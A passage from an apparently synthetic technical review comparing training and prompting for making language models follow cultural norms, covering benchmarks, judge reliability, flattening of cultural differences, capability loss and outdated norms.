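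| Guo and colleagues | Questions about a culture | Yes, compared with prompting |
| Masoud and colleagues | Surveys and multiple choice | Yes, 30 prompts per country, compared with the untuned model |
| Le Bellier | Multiple choice | No |

Even *CARE* consists mostly of questions about what people do in a culture, rather than tasks that require the model to do it. Three of the six studies include Korean or South Korea, and *CARE* includes Japanese, but none scores honorifics separately, so they can't show whether training would keep a model in haeyo for five sentences.

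Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing conduct in *CRISP*, where models advise a person in a described situation. For example, someone who has just received a present at a German office farewell should open it in front of colleagues. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3 4B's score for appropriate advice from 3.27 to 3.69 out of 5, and to 3.86 with an added reward for identifying the norm. The study does not compare this training with a better prompt.

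### What training costs

Training needs data or a reliable judge. Guo and colleagues employed 18 native speakers for three well-resourced languages. CultureRL replaces native speakers with a survey and a language model, but that model has to recognise whether an answer follows the norm. In a check of 101 answers against Chinese norms, it agreed with human labels 81 per cent of the time. A poor judge can make the trained model worse. On *CultureForest*, a second test of conduct that Yuan and colleagues used, training with a general-purpose reward model cut Qwen3 4B's score from 56.2 to 24.0. Their own reward model, trained on cultural norms, raised it to 57.6. LLM judges often miss Korean speech levels, so using one as the reward could teach a model to mix them. A mechanical check of verb endings might work for Korean instead, but Javanese would need a dictionary or a trained classifier.

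If each culture has its own model or adapter, the system must select the right one for each user. The user's language may not be enough to go on, since someone who writes in Spanish might live in Madrid or Buenos Aires. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to manage several cultures at once and treats a single known culture as an ideal set-up.

A single model for every culture avoids that choice, and in CultureRL it matched the surveys better, but it can also make cultures look alike. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small models on survey answers from 14 countries and prompted them to answer as particular people, such as a female teacher in China. Their answers moved closer to real respondents' answers, by up to 12 points. But the models also learned to give the most popular answer for nearly every person they played. The average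 difference between answers for people from different countries fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 with prompting alone to below 11 after fine-tuning, compared with 37.9 among real people.

This training can also weaken other abilities. Before assistant training, Llama 3.1 8B had a general-knowledge score of 35, which the survey adapters changed to between 20 (Turkish) and 49 (Bengali). In the assistant version, training on the *NormAd* stories alone cut the score from 45 to 20. Guessing among four options should give about 25, so the drop probably reflects unusable answers rather than lost knowledge. Such damage isn't inevitable, since mixing the stories with survey data raised the score to 50, and Guo and colleagues found no general harm from preference training.

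Norms trained into a model also go out of date. CultureRL's norms come from a survey wave that began in 2017, and updating them means training the model again, whereas a developer can correct a prompt in a minute. In *CALM* (2025), Shen, Cai and colleagues object that training usually treats culture as fixed, though they also find prompting brittle.

*NORMCRAFT* uses a separate norm writer as a compromise, because the norms it writes remain visible as text that a developer can correct. Zhang and colleagues compared this with training the answering model itself. On SafeWorld, the fine-tuned model gave a correct norm in 58.8 per cent of answers, against 58.6 per cent with three exemplars in the prompt instead. Fine-tuning also cut accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 94.0 to 83.5 per cent, while the exemplars raised it to 96.2. Training only the norm writer raised the SafeWorld figure to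 76.8 per cent, but an untrained norm writer with three exemplars reached 74.1. When two people rated the answers to 50 of the questions, the untrained writer scored 75 per cent and the trained one 73.
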